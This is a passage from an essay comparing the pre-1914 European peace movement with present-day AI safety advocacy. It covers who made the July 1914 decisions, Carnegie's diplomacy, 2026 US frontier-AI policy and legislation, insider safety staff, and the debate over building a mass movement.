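Others object to the idea that a race is unavoidable once it has started. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She points out that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk have all called AI a huge risk while continuing to build it. They are rich, clever and very well connected, and one of them was on a world-champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about the alliances of Europe before the First World War. She asks whether they would really be unable to get the cooperation they needed and work out how to police a pause if they decided together that they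 wanted one. She asks the same about the leader of China, who presumably does not want a disaster in his own country either.

Fearon's model offers part of an answer. The four men might all want a pause and still be unable to trust each other to keep it. They also answer to investors, and American antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree to. But Grace is right that the model describes an obstacle and does not prove that it can't be overcome. People who invoke a commitment problem often say only that there is a race, when the problem is a reason to work hard on inspections and penalties.

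The Kaiser and the tsar, who were cousins, could easily reach each other by telegram in July 1914, but they had less than a week and no agreed way of checking what each other's armies were doing. The heads of the AI companies have had much longer, since at least May 2023.

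## Who made the decisions and whom the advocates reached

The Kaiser and the tsar could try to stop a war by telegram because so few people had to agree. *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* (Herwig 2011) finds that in each country a group of five, eight or perhaps ten people decided to fight, with a slightly larger group in Britain. That makes thirty to forty people across the five capitals that turned a Balkan quarrel into a general war. The peace movement had 190 societies in Europe and some very well-connected patrons, so it could reasonably have hoped to know many of these decision-makers.

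### The men of July 1914

| Capital | Who decided | The peace movement's nearest contact |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Emperor Franz Joseph; the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold; the war and finance ministers; the heads of the Austrian and Hungarian governments | Deputies in a parliament that was not sitting |
| Berlin | Kaiser Wilhelm II; the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg; the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn; the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke | Carnegie's meetings with the Kaiser |
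| St. Petersburg | Tsar Nicholas II; the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov; the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov; the chief of the general staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich; the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein | The tsar himself, who had called the first Hague conference |
| Paris | President Raymond Poincaré and, to a lesser extent, the premier, René Viviani | Senators such as Paul d'Estournelles de Constant |
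| London | The prime minister, Herbert Asquith; the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey; the rest of the cabinet | Several ministers, including Carnegie's friend John Morley |

The peace movement had preferred to influence governments through parliaments, but parliaments played almost no part in the decisions to go to war. The Austrian prime minister had suspended parliament in March 1914, so the deputies who had joined the Inter-Parliamentary Union had no chamber in which to object. The German parliament could refuse money for a war, but it did not vote until August 4, three days after Germany had declared war on Russia. The French constitution required both chambers to consent before the president declared war, but they were in recess, and the government argued that no vote was necessary because Germany had attacked.

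Two of the men in the table tried to stop the move toward war. On July 28 the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the Austrian ultimatum and decided there was no longer any reason for war. Falkenhayn told him that he no longer controlled the matter. The next evening the tsar canceled a general mobilization, but a day later Sazonov talked him into ordering it again. Yanushkevich had promised to smash his telephone once he had the order, so that nobody could reach him to reverse it. In Vienna the Hungarian leader, István Tisza, opposed an attack on Serbia for about a week before he gave way.

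Herwig uses the two monarchs' hesitation as evidence that the war was not inevitable. Their hesitation also suggests that advocates needed to reach the advisers, especially the generals. The peace societies had appealed to monarchs and ministers, and had no influence over Moltke or Yanushkevich.

### Strong in Boston, weak in Berlin

The peace movement mostly reached members of parliament, lawyers, clergymen and teachers. *The princess at the conference* (Somsen, 2021) describes the movement as largely middle-class and upper-middle-class, with a conspicuous number of aristocrats. These people were influential in peacetime, but very few of them would be consulted about mobilization.

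Peace advocates were also scarce in the countries whose governments made the decisions of July 1914. The United States had the three endowments and more than forty-five new societies, but it took no part in those decisions. Germany had about 10,000 peace society members in a population of about 67 million. In 1900 the German Peace Society had moved its head office from Berlin, where the chancellor was, to Stuttgart, which was closer to its supporters in the southwest. In *Imperial Germany and a World Without War* (1975), Roger Chickering attributes much of the German movement's weakness to a political culture that took conflict between nations for granted. Russia had a few small societies, all founded after the revolution of 1905.

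The movement was about to pay more attention to Vienna. The Universal Peace Congress was due to meet there in September 1914, and Bertha von Suttner had been helping prepare it. She died on June 21, a week before the murder of Franz Ferdinand, and the congress never took place.

Peace societies grew where governments tolerated criticism and armies had less prestige, and those were not the countries most likely to start a war. An energetic organizer could have done little to change this. A peace society could not have gained a million members in St. Petersburg unless the Russian government had tolerated more criticism and the army had had less prestige.

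London was an exception, because the movement was strong there and had friends in the cabinet. Carnegie had written to one of them, Morley, every Sunday for decades. In early August most ministers were reluctant to fight, and Herwig describes how a "resolute minority" led by Grey turned them into a "reluctant majority" for war. The German threat to Belgium helped Grey a great deal. Morley resigned, as did John Burns, a former trade unionist. Two other ministers offered their resignations and then withdrew them.

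So the peace movement had a supporter in the British cabinet, Morley, but he resigned. If he had stayed and won the argument, he might have kept Britain out of the war, but by then Germany was already at war with Russia. Governments had made the most important decisions earlier, in the capitals where the movement was weak.

### A festival of roses

Suttner's 1911 novel, translated as *When Thoughts Will Soar*, gives a good idea of how she thought influence worked. John Toker, an American philanthropist modeled on Carnegie, invites brilliant scientists and artists to a yearly festival of roses in Lucerne. They lecture on microbes, radium and flying suits to an audience of European nobles while a great war threatens. A French senator and an American statesman, modeled on d'Estournelles and Elihu Root, propose that the guests issue a joint statement urging those in power to prevent the war.

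Somsen points out that Suttner never explains how the lectures lead to peace. Suttner describes one speech as full of bold thought and keen wit but doesn't say what it was about. In Somsen's reading, the content did not matter much to her. She believed that great minds stood above nations, and that statesmen who heard them would rise above national interests too.

Suttner anticipated the obvious objection by having a member of her fictional audience ask how a few "self-conceited people making speeches" can make the world better, and complain that lectures only make people sleepy. Reviewers liked the book's ideas, but it sold badly, and it would be unfair to treat it as the program of the whole movement. Still, the belief that eminent people have authority in matters of war was common in the peace movement. A similar belief persists today, since the 2023 statement on AI extinction received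 much of its attention because of who had signed it.

### Carnegie's route to the Kaiser

Carnegie tried to win over rulers rather than the general public. His biographer, David Nasaw, told HistoryNet that Carnegie believed in the "great man" theory, that presidents, emperors and people like himself made history. He had succeeded at everything else he had tried, and he expected to succeed at diplomacy.

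Carnegie's most ambitious attempt relied on Theodore Roosevelt. After Roosevelt left the White House in 1909, Carnegie helped pay for his hunting expedition in Africa. In return, Carnegie asked him to visit Europe afterward and broker a peace between the Kaiser and King Edward VII. Roosevelt agreed, and in his Nobel Prize acceptance speech in Norway on May 5, 1910, he called for a "League of Peace" among the great powers.

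Roosevelt privately despised Carnegie, his sponsor. In 1905 he had written to the American ambassador in London that he had tried hard to like Carnegie and found it difficult. Nasaw says that Roosevelt ridiculed Carnegie in private and opposed his ideas about arbitration and a world court, but needed him because most Republican businessmen regarded Roosevelt as a radical and Carnegie was the main industrialist who stood by him. When Roosevelt met the Kaiser, he told him that war was sometimes necessary and that no leader should embrace pacifism.

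King Edward had died on May 6, a few days before Roosevelt reached Berlin, and his death ended Carnegie's plan. It probably would have failed anyway. The British cabinet decided on war, so Edward could not have promised much. Austria-Hungary, where the crisis of 1914 began, was not part of the plan.

Carnegie did not give up on the Kaiser. In June 1913, fourteen months before Germany invaded Belgium, he went to Berlin to deliver American peace societies' congratulations on the twenty-fifth year of Wilhelm's reign. According to Carnegie's *Autobiography* (1920), the Kaiser greeted him with "twenty-five years of peace", and Carnegie replied that "in this noblest of all missions you are our chief ally".

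Carnegie had some evidence for this view, though it looks absurd now. Germany had fought no European war under Wilhelm, although its colonial wars included the slaughter of the Herero in southwest Africa. 1914-1918-online notes that the great powers usually settled their crises by conferences and mediation in these years, and avoided a large war several times. The Kaiser also hesitated on July 28. But Carnegie was wrong to think that the Kaiser was steady. On July 5 Wilhelm had promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it decided, and at the end of the month he let his advisers overrule him.

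The tsar would have been just as easy to misread. His government warned in its invitation to the first Hague conference, quoted on the history site 239 Days, that the arms race would "inevitably lead to the very cataclysm" that everyone wanted to avoid.

"Neglect" is therefore the wrong word, because it hides three problems that need different remedies. The peace societies had no access to Berchtold's circle or the Russian general staff, and could have got it only through intermediaries in Vienna and St. Petersburg. Carnegie had plenty of access to Roosevelt but no influence on his beliefs about war. A large bloc of voters might have helped there, but more meetings would not have. Carnegie also misjudged the Kaiser, and needed franker advice from people who had worked with him.

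### Who controls frontier AI

A list of the people who decide about frontier AI would be about as short as Herwig's. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other developers. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis run these companies, and Hassabis answers to Google. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

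All of them depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. The American government controls which of these chips China may buy. In China, the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee, led by Xi Jinping, can overrule any company.

AI safety advocates are much better placed geographically than Suttner was. Most of the decision-makers work around San Francisco, in London or in Washington, where the AI safety field is strongest. The field is far weaker in Beijing and, as far as anyone can tell, at the chip companies.

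Decisions about AI are also made repeatedly. In 1914 governments made a handful of choices in about a month, and after that the war could no longer be prevented. The leaders of AI companies and governments make new decisions with every training run, release and export license, so an advocate who loses one argument gets another chance within weeks. But winning is also less final, since a company that delays one model can release the next.

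### Washington in the summer of 2026

The American president's part in these decisions grew quickly in 2026. On June 2, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to determine which ones the framework covered. The order also specified that its section on the framework did not authorize mandatory licensing.

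Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable, the publicly available version of Mythos. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users and restored them on July 1.

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Altman called this "bad news". The government approved a broad launch on July 8. By early August the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework, but it did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and who has access to it, questions that nobody outside the government and the companies could answer.

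This was one of the strongest restraints any government had put on a frontier model, and safety advocates do not seem to have caused it. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Officials had no formal tests or agreed thresholds, according to the same article, and their bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to letting one president control releases in secret.

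The episode is encouraging for advocates who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model, because it showed that officials can do so in a day. But it also made access to a few officials extremely valuable, which is worrying because companies have better access than most nonprofits.

On September 16 the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), which lobbies for AI safeguards, they asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws. They warned that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

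Thirteen days later the president announced a voluntary agreement in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In early December the task force in charge of the accord set deadlines for four of its goals under the nonbinding deal (Political Wire 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

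The advocates got the audits they wanted, at least on paper, without the legal force they had said was essential.

Congress has since moved closer to what the letter asked for. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

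- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check the models.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent checkers, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for harm their models do to others without being told to. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which in effect would let them ban fully automated AI research.

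The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other bills have none. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once.

American lawmakers are a better audience for advocates than the deputies of 1914 were. They can pass a law before a crisis instead of approving money after one, and they can summon people for questioning. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known. But advocates still have to persuade Trump to sign a bill, or persuade two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

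### Safety advocates inside the companies

The largest difference from 1914 is that many AI safety advocates work for the people they want to influence, whereas Moltke had no pacifists on his staff. A safety researcher at an AI company can test a model before its release, argue with the people who built it and sometimes speak to the chief executive. If access were enough, the AI safety movement should be doing far better than the peace movement did.

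Some AI safety donors paid directly for access, as Carnegie did. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, sought a say in how OpenAI handled safety. It gave the company $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They didn't accuse him of building unsafe AI, so the firing was not simply a vote on safety. But they had the legal power to remove him, and Carnegie never had comparable power over anyone in Berlin. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, as did one of the four directors, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Altman returned after five days, and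 Toner lost her seat.

Employees have power over an AI company because it can't easily replace them. In the clearest use of that power so far, employees brought back a chief executive whom the board had removed. Many of those employees also held shares that they were about to sell at a high price.

Safety staff have won resources, but not always kept them. Transformer credits researchers inside the companies with getting significant computing power for alignment work. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Fortune later reported that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Both leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to do similar work.

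People who took government jobs have a somewhat better record. Transformer counts Joe Biden's short-lived executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act among their successes. European governments have since moved to weaken and delay parts of the AI Act, but the British institute survived and inspired similar bodies abroad.

Anthropic makes the inside argument on a larger scale. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains the company's long-standing theory that building leading models gives it access to policymakers in Washington, whom it can press for rules against catastrophic risks. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim found it much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make it legally harder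 to stop dangerous models than it already was. A company may have good reasons to circulate a modest bill, such as believing that a stronger one can't pass. But if advocates with access to policymakers ask for less than members of the House have already proposed, it is hard to see what purpose that access serves.

The most recent evidence is mixed. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer think the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and some with direct knowledge of the models feared that profits would come first.

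Mills also reports some changes, so staff access may have brought some influence. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. But outside incidents such as the Hugging Face breach and the risk of regulation pushed in the same direction, and an outsider can't easily separate their effects from those of staff pressure.

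So far the insiders seem to have affected how and when companies build more powerful models, but there is little sign that they have changed whether companies build them. Their influence is still useful, because a delay of a few months might be enough to find a serious fault. That benefit has to be weighed against the charge of "safetywashing", that respected safety researchers make a company look responsible while it carries on as before.

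Morley faced a similar choice. He could stay in a cabinet that was about to do something he thought disastrous, or resign and lose his vote. He resigned quietly, and the cabinet went ahead without him. Several hundred senior researchers leaving an AI company together would have more influence, as the threat of mass resignations at OpenAI showed in 2023, but they would first have to agree on what they wanted.

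### Reaching Chinese experts

In China, AI safety advocates face the closest equivalent to the problem the peace movement had with the governments in Vienna and Berlin. Western groups can't lobby the Standing Committee, and a Chinese protest group like PauseAI would soon be shut down. Apart from the meetings between Trump and Xi, most contact with China on catastrophic risk has been through scientists.

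The best-known effort is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings that began in England in October 2023. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several senior Chinese researchers agreed on a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. The list was not binding, but it was more specific than most of what governments had signed.

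One of the Chinese participants was Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest honor. In June 2024 Xi wrote him a public letter praising his work. This suggests that at least one participant in these meetings has a hearing in Beijing that no German pacifist had in Berlin. But the letter was about science and teaching, and it doesn't prove that Yao has changed Xi's mind about anything.

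In Vienna, Heinrich Lammasch, the umpire in the Muscat dhows case, was a little like Yao. He was a respected law professor who sat in the Austrian upper house and had advised his government at both Hague conferences. He knew better than almost anyone how an international inquiry into the assassination might work, but he was not on the small ministerial council that decided on war.

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, led by Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist from Xi'an. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Foreign advocates are unlikely to address such a meeting, but they can get to know the researchers who might. They will have to look beyond the Chinese scientists who already attend AI safety conferences and learn which experts officials consult on urgent decisions.

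## Expert circles or mass support

German generals could ignore a peace society, but the socialists had too many voters for the government to ignore them entirely. In the 1912 election, the Social Democratic Party won about 4.25 million votes, a third of the total, and more seats than any other party. The liberal peace movement never had that kind of support in any country, and for most of its history it didn't try very hard to get it. AI safety advocates disagree about whether to seek mass support.

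### Why the societies stayed small

Egefur puts membership in early 1914 at about one million for the organizations linked to the International Peace Bureau and about four million for the parties of the Second International. The first figure looks generous, since only about 10,000 of those members were in Germany. The German Social Democrats alone had about a million dues-paying members.

Women campaigners also collected millions of signatures for petitions to the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907. But signing a petition takes much less commitment than joining a society, and hardly any of these women could vote. In 1907, Finland, then part of the Russian Empire, was the only place in Europe where women could vote for a national parliament.

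The societies stayed small partly because they wanted to persuade rulers, and a few eminent names seemed more useful for that than a crowd. Respectability also gave them some protection against the suspicion that they were unpatriotic. In 1911 Frederick Lynch, a minister active in the movement, compared the New York Peace Society's dinners to a Chamber of Commerce banquet. Carnegie's endowment then made members even less necessary in America.

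The Peace Bureau made plans to recruit workers but followed them up only occasionally. Its congresses passed resolutions pointing out that workers suffered most from war and that many governments spent over half their budgets on the military. In a 1904 resolution, delegates first mentioned the workers' help in organizing the congress, then quickly added that capitalist companies loved peace too.

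Most socialists would have found this absurd, because they believed that capitalist states fought over markets and that wars would continue until capitalism ended. The Bureau claimed to act for all of humanity and hoped to soften the workers' demands for the sake of unity. Each movement was in effect asking the other to give up one of its main beliefs.

Jean Jaurès in France, Eduard Bernstein in Germany, Hjalmar Branting in Sweden and several British labor leaders worked with the liberal societies anyway. The German party's leaders resisted cooperation for years, and the International became open to it only shortly before the war. Egefur also suspects that the two movements tended to be strong in different countries. Germany had a huge socialist party and a weak peace movement, while France had a strong peace movement and divided socialists. If so, an alliance would have given the German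 pacifists the mass support they lacked.

It is less clear that an alliance would have prevented the war. The socialists had many supporters, and during the Balkan War of 1912 they planned to resist a wider war with coordinated mass protests. But in August 1914 their deputies in Berlin and Paris voted to fund the war. A large movement can fail if its members believe their own country is under attack.

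### The women's march down Fifth Avenue

On August 29, 1914, about 1,500 women marched silently down Fifth Avenue in New York. Most wore black dresses, and those without one wore black armbands. Their only flag was a white banner with a dove. Fanny Garrison Villard, who was seventy, chaired the committee that organized the march.

The established American peace groups published, lectured and held dinners, and women had almost no say in how the endowments spent their money. In January 1915 Villard, the suffrage leader Carrie Chapman Catt and the Chicago social reformer Jane Addams helped found the Woman's Peace Party, with Addams as president. Any woman could join for a dollar a year. The party called for mediation by neutral countries, limits on armaments, democratic control of foreign policy, and votes for women. The public meeting after its founding convention drew so many people that the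 organizers had to turn away about 500, even after opening a second room.

Public pressure had at least one plausible success in these years. In June 1916 American and Mexican troops fought at Carrizal, in northern Mexico, and the two countries came close to war. The American Union Against Militarism, which shared many members with the Woman's Peace Party, bought newspaper space to publish an American officer's account that put much of the blame on the American side. Many people sent the White House letters and telegrams opposing war, and President Wilson negotiated. He had other reasons to avoid war with Mexico, especially the danger of war with Germany, so the campaigners can't claim all the credit. But they had supporters ready to act within days, which the lawyers of the Carnegie Endowment never had.

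The alliance with the suffrage movement was less reliable. Catt at first doubted that peace marches would help women get the vote, and joined partly because she came to think suffragists would gain from it. In early 1917, as the United States moved toward war, she offered the government the suffrage movement's help. Her main cause was the vote, and supporting the war looked like a better way to win it.

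### Leicht's case against building a movement

Catt's change of sides is an early example of something that worries the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published about two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025, he gives several reasons for thinking a popular movement for AI safety would do more harm than good.

One problem is that a movement can't easily change its demands. People join for a specific goal and feel betrayed if the leaders drop it. But nobody knows yet which AI safety policies will work, and the answer changes as the technology does. Leicht thinks that if campaigners had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or a training limit of 10^25 operations, their demand would already be unworkable. He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union,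 which could unite people with very different motives behind one unchanging policy.

A movement for AI safety would also find it hard to tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits if the numbers stop falling, but nobody can measure the risk of human extinction in the same way. Leicht adds that an apparent victory, such as a company keeping a powerful model for internal use, may make things worse.

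He therefore expects other causes to take over. To attract a crowd, organizers would have to appeal to people angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or big technology companies. Those concerns are easier to explain than loss of control and more useful to politicians, so they would gradually become the movement's focus. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that regulate AI but do little about catastrophic risk.

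Leicht's last worry is that public support will look bought. A senator who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the millions of people who may quietly agree with them. If the senator learns that a foundation paid to organize the activists, he or she may doubt that those millions exist, even if they do. Extreme protesters could also damage the reputation of moderate experts. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly distinct, but it would be difficult to keep them distinct in a field where both may have the same donors.

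Leicht would rather see narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has campaigned for laws against child sexual abuse material. He thinks similar groups could work on labor or artists' copyright without having to present themselves mainly as AI safety groups.

### The case for having voters

Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Leicht's view is typical of the field's "anti-politics". McCoy argues that Congress will eventually pass AI laws and that whichever organized groups take part will shape them. In McCoy's view, experts can't match the industry's money unless they are "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together".

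John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, makes a similar argument. His main concern is extinction, but he wants advocates to approach people who are worried about their children or a nearby data center and start with those worries. He thinks the field is stuck because it relies on insiders.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. The bill was moderate, and some famous researchers supported it, but several leading AI companies fought it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker law, which mainly requires companies to be open about their safety practices. Expert advocacy without many voters behind it was able to get a transparency law but not mandatory audits.

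Leicht's point about outdated demands also applies to experts. The peace lawyers kept asking for arbitration for twenty-five years, though they had very few ordinary members to hold them to it. Specialists chose the threshold of 10^25 operations that is still in the EU's AI Act. A small group can change its mind faster than a large one, but it doesn't always.

### The moratorium and who defeated it

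In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Leicht gives much of the credit to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who spoke for populist conservatives. He says PauseAI's contribution was tiny by comparison, and he thinks that was lucky, because the senators believed the opposition was genuine and the moratorium's supporters could not blame it on an organized campaign. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors, who had their own powers to protect, also objected.

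McCoy's side can also claim this vote, because the senators were responding to voters and state officials rather than to papers on alignment. I think the episode shows that public support matters, but we can't learn much from it about whether advocates can build that support, since most of it already existed. Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one. The victory didn't last long either, as in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

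### Small protests with large partners

The 2026 protests about the AI race itself were small. According to Transformer, a March rally in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Villard's committee brought out several times as many in 1914. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people came to a rally of the same name in September.

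The campaigners have done better at finding partners. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and several Christian groups. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also endorsed it. The Peace Bureau never won similar support from the trade unions of its day, though an endorsement commits a union to very little.

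In September the heads of the leading AI companies began calling for slower development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI work. The argument had spread as far as Fight for the Future, a group best known for opposing surveillance. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group told its supporters to distrust the executives but believe them about the danger.

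A national walkout followed on October 20. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Public Citizen among the partners. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and better regulation from Congress.

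The walkout's publicity is a fair test of Leicht's prediction about other causes. The organizers opened with warnings from AI researchers and executives that AI could kill everyone or escape control. They then promised not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and complained of stolen work, lost jobs and damage to the climate. Extinction had become one concern among several, but the main demand, a freeze, was still something a person worried about extinction would want.

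The evidence of capture is stronger in party politics. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes Humans First as conservative-led. In October the group published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls on chips and visa restrictions. Export controls are a normal demand in AI safety, but visa restrictions have at most a loose connection with it. McCoy runs the same group's outreach to the left, so it may be trying to hold together people who agree on very little else. Progressive groups made their own demands that month. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation.

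Some evidence also supports Leicht's fear of guilt by association. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism led to few attacks on oil executives. That is plausible, but one successful attack could badly damage a young movement.

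### Worried people and their votes

Worry about AI is widespread in the United States. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In an early 2026 NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters gave AI a worse net rating than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

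But most of these people are worried about something other than extinction. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked much higher. A campaign that talked only about extinction would therefore start with the concern the fewest people share. The poll also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although men fill most of the technical jobs in AI safety.

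Measuring how many people vote because of AI is harder. *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), a Tech Insider headline republished by the privacy group EPIC, suggests that a majority do. But Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls cared most about the economy. Both could be right, since a person may mention AI when a pollster brings it up but still vote based on prices, and many people worry about AI because of their job or electricity bill.

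Data centers connect these worries most directly. They are large and noisy and use a lot of power, and residents can oppose one at a town meeting without a view on superintelligence. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that anger over data centers helped shape key races. Some AI safety advocates welcome this opposition because frontier models need data centers. But if one county refuses a data center, the company can usually build it in another, so local victories may do little to slow the development of the most powerful models.

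The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) puts their gains at seven or more Senate seats and over two dozen House districts. Stan found that most of the Republicans backed by the AI super PACs lost. Public First, which had campaigned for stronger safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

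That is too strong, because Republicans lost all over the country, including many whom the AI industry had never supported. The results do show that politicians could attack AI without obvious harm to themselves. But a new member of Congress who won by campaigning against a data center may still have no opinion about who should audit OpenAI. Leicht's experts would be useful for explaining that question to them.

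### The nuclear freeze

Many campaigners now take the American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as their model. Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, traces it to veterans of the civil rights and Vietnam protests, who joined older campaigners against the bomb and critics of nuclear power in the late 1970s. Relations with the Soviet Union were worsening at the time, and NATO had decided to put new missiles in Europe.

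*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) argues for copying them. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, wrote a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had usually opposed a single weapon, which led to technical arguments, or had asked one side to disarm alone. Forsberg expected a simple demand on both countries to be much more popular.

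She was right. That November, campaigners put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote, in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later votes covered about a third of the American electorate, and the freeze won almost everywhere. The campaign brought together unions, retired admirals, pacifists and people who wanted a balanced budget, and the Catholic bishops gave it much of its moral authority. On June 12, 1982, a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Lovely gives the usual estimate of one million people, while a caption in *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation* (Solomon, 2023) gives 750,000.

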